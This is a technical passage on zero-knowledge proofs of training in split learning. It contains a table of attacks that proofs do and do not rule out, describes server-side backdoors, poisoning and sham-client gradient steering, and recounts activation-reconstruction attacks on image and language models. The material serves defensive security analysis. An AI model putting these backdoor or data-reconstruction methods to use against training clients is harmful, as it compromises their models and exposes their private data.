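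Formal verification goes further and proves mathematically that a circuit allows only the intended results. The published examples are mostly small. zkSecurity compared several frameworks on circuits that, for example, recognise zero or compute a weighted sum, with processor instructions among the larger examples. Xue and colleagues point out that general-purpose solvers do not scale to machine-learning circuits, which had up to 25.3 million constraints in their tests. These circuits mostly repeat the same few building blocks hundreds of times, so a proof about one ReLU block can cover every copy. The connections between blocks need a separate proof, and the gaps in ZKSL's published algorithm and Sharma's protocol are in those connections.

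## What an accepted proof leaves open

Suppose nobody has the setup secret, the verification key belongs to the right circuit, and the circuit fully enforces the computation. A client that accepts a proof in round $t$ then knows that the values it received were correctly computed from its own messages, the agreed layers and the weights in $C_t$, and that $C_{t+1}$ holds the correctly updated weights. If it has checked every round since the first, it also knows that these weights result from correct training on all the batches so far, starting from the weights in $C_1$. It doesn't know how the server chose the weights in $C_1$, whether the other clients' data were good, or what else the server does with the activations it receives.

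### Attack by attack

The table assumes the forward, backward and update relations described earlier, with the client's messages and the returned gradient as public inputs.

| Attack | Do proofs of training rule it out? | What does the work | What the attacker can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision, or part of the batch left out | Yes | Forward and backward relations | Return approximate or partial results |
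| Skipped weight update | Yes | Update relation, and a client that insists on the last commitment | Keep training with stale weights |
| Training hijacking | Yes, if the loss, architecture and starting weights are fixed | Backward relation | Send any gradient |
| Backdoor or watermark pushed into the client's layers through altered gradients | Yes, on the same conditions | Backward relation | Send any gradient |
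| Backdoor from swapped activations and labels | Yes | The client's own activations and labels as public inputs | Prove a round on the altered batch |
| Backdoor added to the server partition after training | No | Forward relation for every later prediction, checked against the final commitment | Answer from the altered model |
| Different model swapped in after training | No | The same | Answer from any model |
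| Backdoor in the starting weights | No | Commitment to a public model, or a jointly chosen seed | Train a prepared model correctly |
| Poisoned data from another client | No | Checks on that client's data or layers, as in *ZORRO* | Have the server train correctly on the poison |

Two published backdoors fall into the sixth row. Dullahan retrains the server partition after training. SBAT, as Khan and Michalas describe it, embeds the trigger directly in the server's network after training and does not alter gradients or training data. The client can defend against these attacks by keeping the last commitment. If it receives the finished weights, it can recompute the commitment and compare the two. If the server keeps the weights and sells predictions, each prediction needs a proof of the forward pass, but all the proofs can use the same commitment because the weights no longer change.

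It is unclear whether a proof would catch SLADV, because Khan and Michalas describe it in two ways. In one passage it is tampering with model updates, which the update relation would catch. In another it is an attack that uses a surrogate model and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. No relation catches adversarial examples, because even a correctly trained model gives the wrong answer on them.

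The eighth row has a smaller gap. A commitment to a public model shows that the server started from that model, but the public model may already contain a backdoor.

Claims in the literature go furthest beyond the proofs when they concern data poisoning. Alaa and colleagues say that their design also protects against clients that manipulate their input data, provided the honest participants share a small set of validated samples unknown to the attackers. The proof does not help against this attack, because a client that runs its layers correctly on manipulated images can still produce a valid proof. The shared samples might reveal a general loss of quality, but not a backdoor, which affects only samples that carry the attacker's mark. Khan and Michalas also list clean-label poisoning, in which the altered images keep their correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

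Poisoning also weakens the rows marked "yes" when several clients take part. The server may collude with a client, as Zheng and colleagues allow, or enrol one of its own. In the U-shaped variant, this sham client supplies the gradient $g_u$, which the relations take as given. After round 1 of the two-unit example, the second unit had weights $(-2, 3)$ and bias $-1$. If the sham client sends $z = (0, 1)$ and $g_u = (0, -10)$, the correct update changes the weights to $(-2, 8)$ and the bias to $4$. The server can therefore move its weights a long way between two honest rounds, with a valid proof for every step. Limiting the size of gradients slows this down, but the clients also have to control who may join.

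### When a hijacking gradient is the correct one

Once the parties have fixed the loss, the architecture and the weights in $C_t$, only one gradient satisfies the backward relation for the client's batch. A proof for a hijacker's gradient, $\nabla_z \log(1 - D(z))$, fails because that gradient would have to match the correct one in thousands of coordinates.

If the server may choose the loss and the architecture, it can declare its discriminator $D$ to be the server partition and $\log(1 - \hat{y})$ to be the loss. The hijacking gradient is then the one the backward relation requires.

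Fixing both still leaves the starting weights. Suppose the task is to tell two equally common classes apart, with the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The server prepares weights for which its layers give both classes a probability of one half when the activations look like its own encoder's output, and otherwise give the first class 99%. The average loss is

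$$-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69 \qquad \text{in the first case, and} \qquad -\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.99 + \ln 0.01) \approx 2.31 \qquad \text{in the second.}$$

The client's layers can lower the loss by imitating the encoder, so correct gradients push them to do so. The update relation limits the damage because correct updates soon train the server partition to separate the classes, and the server can't retrain its disguised discriminator as the client's layers change. It is unclear how far such an attack would get before training undid it. However, the server could use a sham client to try to steer its own weights back. Without the update relation, the server doesn't need a sham client because it can commit to a fresh discriminator in every round.

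In the U-shaped variant, the client computes the loss itself, so only the architecture and the starting weights need fixing.

### What an obedient server can reconstruct

Zero knowledge protects the server's weights but not the client's cut activations, which are public inputs that the server needs unencrypted to run its layers. These activations reach the server alongside the proof, although Alaa and colleagues count privacy among the benefits of their design because the proof reveals nothing about the data.

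*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, CVPR 2024) gave an early demonstration of the danger with FORA, a feature-oriented reconstruction attack. The server trains the agreed model correctly, but it also trains a substitute for the client's layers on public images, using a discriminator and a statistical distance to make the substitute's outputs resemble the client's activations. Training hijacking also uses a discriminator, but it changes the client's layers, while FORA changes only the server's private copy. The server then trains a decoder for the substitute and applies it to the activations it recorded in the last round.

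FORA works without knowledge of the client's model architecture. Using 10,000 public portraits, it reconstructed CelebA images with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 17.11 decibels, or a typical pixel error of 14% of the brightness range. The earlier passive attacks PCAT and UnSplit had errors of 25% and 37%, although PCAT had access to a tenth of the client's private images. On CIFAR-10, FORA's reconstructions looked almost the same as those from a hijacking attack that was allowed to run undetected. Gradients Scrutinizer flagged the hijacking attack but not FORA.

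*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes SDAR, another passive attack that uses the server partition. The server trains an imitation of the client's layers on public labelled data so that the server partition classifies the imitation's outputs correctly. The imitation therefore learns to produce outputs in a format that the agreed model can process. The server partition is frozen during this training and changes only through the client's batches, as the update relation requires. Discriminators keep the imitation and its decoder from fitting the public data too closely.

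On CIFAR-10, with the first seven blocks of a standard image network on the client, SDAR reconstructed the client's images with a mean squared error below 0.025 in both variants of split learning. In the U-shaped variant, the server also trained an imitation of the client's last layers and inferred more than 98% of the labels the client withheld. Reconstruction became harder when the client held more layers or narrower ones.

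*LightSplit* repeated the attack in 2026 with a shallower cut. Its reconstructions scored 0.83 out of 1 for structural similarity to the real images. Its defence multiplies the activations by a fixed random matrix and sends only the shorter result. Shrinking 4,096 values per image to 512 lowered the similarity to 0.52. Across the compression levels tested, accuracy fell by 3.2% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and by 5.0% to 13.7% on CIFAR-100. The projection would also combine well with proofs. With 512 values per image, the public inputs would include an eighth as many activations for the client to check, and the server would have to prove only one more multiplication by a known matrix.

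*What Your Features Reveal* (2025) trains its decoder on pairs of images and activations, again without the client's architecture or weights. It assumes that the attacker can query the client's layers to get these pairs, which a server normally can't do. But when clients take turns and pass their layers to the next client, a colluding client could generate as many pairs as the server wants.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different activations in a language model, and gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from them. Fan and Wang (2026) use a simpler method in *What Does the Server See?* The server starts from random word vectors and adjusts them over 2,000 steps so that the client's layers turn them into the observed activations. It then replaces each vector with the nearest word or word piece. On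 six Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters, the precision of the recovered text was at least 99.75%, both for general questions and for patients' messages to doctors.

These attacks need the weights of the client's layers, as *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) states. A client that fine-tunes a public model can't keep the starting weights secret, and according to Jin and colleagues, fine-tuning changes them so little that the server can still use its own copy. They gave their attacker the client's current weights after every step. Without a defence, the strongest of their four attacks recovered text that scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap.

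Adding noise to the activations did not help, as the score stayed at about 0.95 or higher in all twelve combinations of model and data set. The noise also left Llama-3.1-8B with 52.5% accuracy on a set of banking requests, below the 54.3% it had before fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues instead have the client pass its activations through a small secret network before sending them, and pass the server's reply through a second one. This cut the score to 0.27 or less, with 66.4% accuracy on the banking requests against 70.9% without protection. Training took about 40% longer, including the one-off preparation. The attacker did not retrain its decoder for the altered activations, since the secret network never leaves the client. A server that found another way to learn that network might do better. Both networks run on the client, so the server's proof would not change.

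A server that obeys the protocol can often, given time, recover images similar to those a hijacker would get, so preventing hijacking protects the client's privacy less than it first seems to. The proofs still matter to a client that defends its data by other means. For example, cutting the network at a deeper layer weakens passive attacks but does little against a hijacker. Because the proofs prevent hijacking, the client can rely on the deeper cut to help.

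### Proofs over encrypted activations

Homomorphic encryption would hide the activations from the server. The client encrypts them, the server computes on the encrypted values, and only the client can decrypt the result. Encryption alone gives no evidence that the server computed correctly, so several designs pair it with proofs.

pvCNN, by Weng, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *pvCNN*, lets a developer prove how well an image network performs on other people's private test data. Weng and colleagues put computation on encrypted data at four to five orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation, so they encrypt only part of the process. The developer runs the first layers on encrypted images. An outside server runs the rest on unencrypted intermediate values, which brings back the leak at the cut. They suggest training the first layers to resist inversion.

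The encrypted part also complicates the proof, because each encrypted value consists of long polynomials. pvCNN checks these at a random point, where two different polynomials almost never have the same value, so the proof can use arithmetic on single numbers instead. It also expresses a whole matrix product as one multiplication gate between matrices. For large matrices, this made proving 13.9 times and setup 17.6 times as fast as with the older circuit form, but the encryption still requires a lot of computation.

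*Mathematical Proposal for Securing Split Learning Using Homomorphic Encryption and Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kokaj and Mollakuqe, 2025) describes HavenSL, a split learning design in which the client sends encrypted activations and the server applies its layers to them. The client proves to the server that it ran its own layers correctly, but the client needs a proof from the server, and the server provides none. Encryption prevents the server from reading the activations, but the server can still encrypt any answer with the client's public key and return it.

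A server that proved its encrypted work would be slowed by both the encryption and the proof. If encryption slows the computation by a factor of 10,000 and proving slows it by another factor of 100, a fine-tuning step that now takes a quarter of a second would take about three days. This estimate is optimistic because the factor of 100 comes from the fastest provers of 2026 on ordinary inference, and Weng and colleagues describe the overhead of proofs over encrypted data as prohibitive in comparison.

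During training, the gradient for the server's weights depends on the activations, so it is encrypted too. Either the server's weights become and stay encrypted, or the client has to decrypt something for the server. Khan, Budzys and Michalas (2024) report in *Make Split, not Hijack* that the gradients the client sent back in an earlier encrypted design gave the server information about its input. A later version reduced this leak, but training remained slow even with only one encrypted layer on the server.

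Their own alternative uses two servers. The client adds a random mask to the activations, and each server evaluates its share of a function that removes the mask's effect. The two partial results add up to the correct output, and neither server learns the activations as long as the two don't pool their shares. On handwritten digits, accuracy stayed above 96%, the same as without protection. Splitting the network made training more than seven times as fast as applying the method to all of it. However, masking does not guarantee a correct result. If the correct partial results are 3 and 4, a server that returns 5 instead of 4 changes the output from 7 to 8, so each server would still have to prove that it computed its part correctly.

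### Bad models, missing answers and failed proofs

A correct computation can produce a bad model. In the toy network with $z = y = 1$ and $w_s = 3$, an agreed learning rate of 3 takes the weight to $-3$, then to 9, then to $-15$. Every update satisfies the relations, but the loss grows without limit. Mislabelled data, a poor architecture or too few digits in the quantized weights can also produce a bad model, even when the training run is provably correct.

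When a client's model performs badly, the proofs shorten the search for the cause. The client can look at the data and the settings without having to consider whether the server skipped work or sent wrong gradients. If a client's data later turn out to be poisoned, the parties can use a log of the commitments to find which rounds used them. If the first bad batch arrived in round 12,000 of 30,000, they can go back to the weights committed in $C_{12{,}000}$ and repeat 18,000 rounds instead of all 30,000, provided the server kept a copy of those weights.

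A proof also can't make the server answer. The server can stop in round 20,000 and keep the weights, or it can answer one hospital and let another's requests time out. The second case is harder to notice, because every completed round is correct while the model drifts towards the first hospital's patients. Alaa and colleagues' protocol discards missing or invalid proofs and excludes the client concerned from the round, but this doesn't protect clients when the server fails.

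The remedies are contractual. Clients can release payment for each round only when its proof passes. They can also require the server to deposit encrypted copies of its weights with a third party and prove that each copy matches the current commitment, so that another server can take over. A public log with deadlines can show whether the server delivered its proof on time. The log should hold only commitments and hashes, because logged activations would be open to the reconstruction attacks described above.

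A rejected proof shows that something in the round was wrong, but the cause may be a memory error, an outdated lookup table or a value outside the agreed range. The client may also have checked the proof against the wrong batch. If the round is repeated on the same activations, an honest server can pass and a dishonest one learns nothing new. A single failure followed by a correct repeat is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. Repeated failures are stronger evidence, especially if the wrong gradients would have benefited the server.

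A failed proof can be traced to the party that made it, whether or not the failure was deliberate. In *ZORRO*, the others can then exclude the client responsible. Its threat model assumes that clients may be anonymous devices but that a server has a reputation to lose, which a traceable failure puts at risk. Zheng and colleagues list auditability as an advantage of their system over Kaizen, because anyone with the log can recheck a non-interactive proof.

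For a faulty message to hold up as evidence in a dispute, the server has to sign each message together with the round number, the commitments and the proof. A secure connection isn't enough, because it authenticates messages only to the two parties at its ends, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the client had invented the faulty message. With the signature, an auditor can rerun the check without the client's data or the server's weights, but needs the activations and gradients that the proof refers to, or their hashes if the circuit uses those instead.
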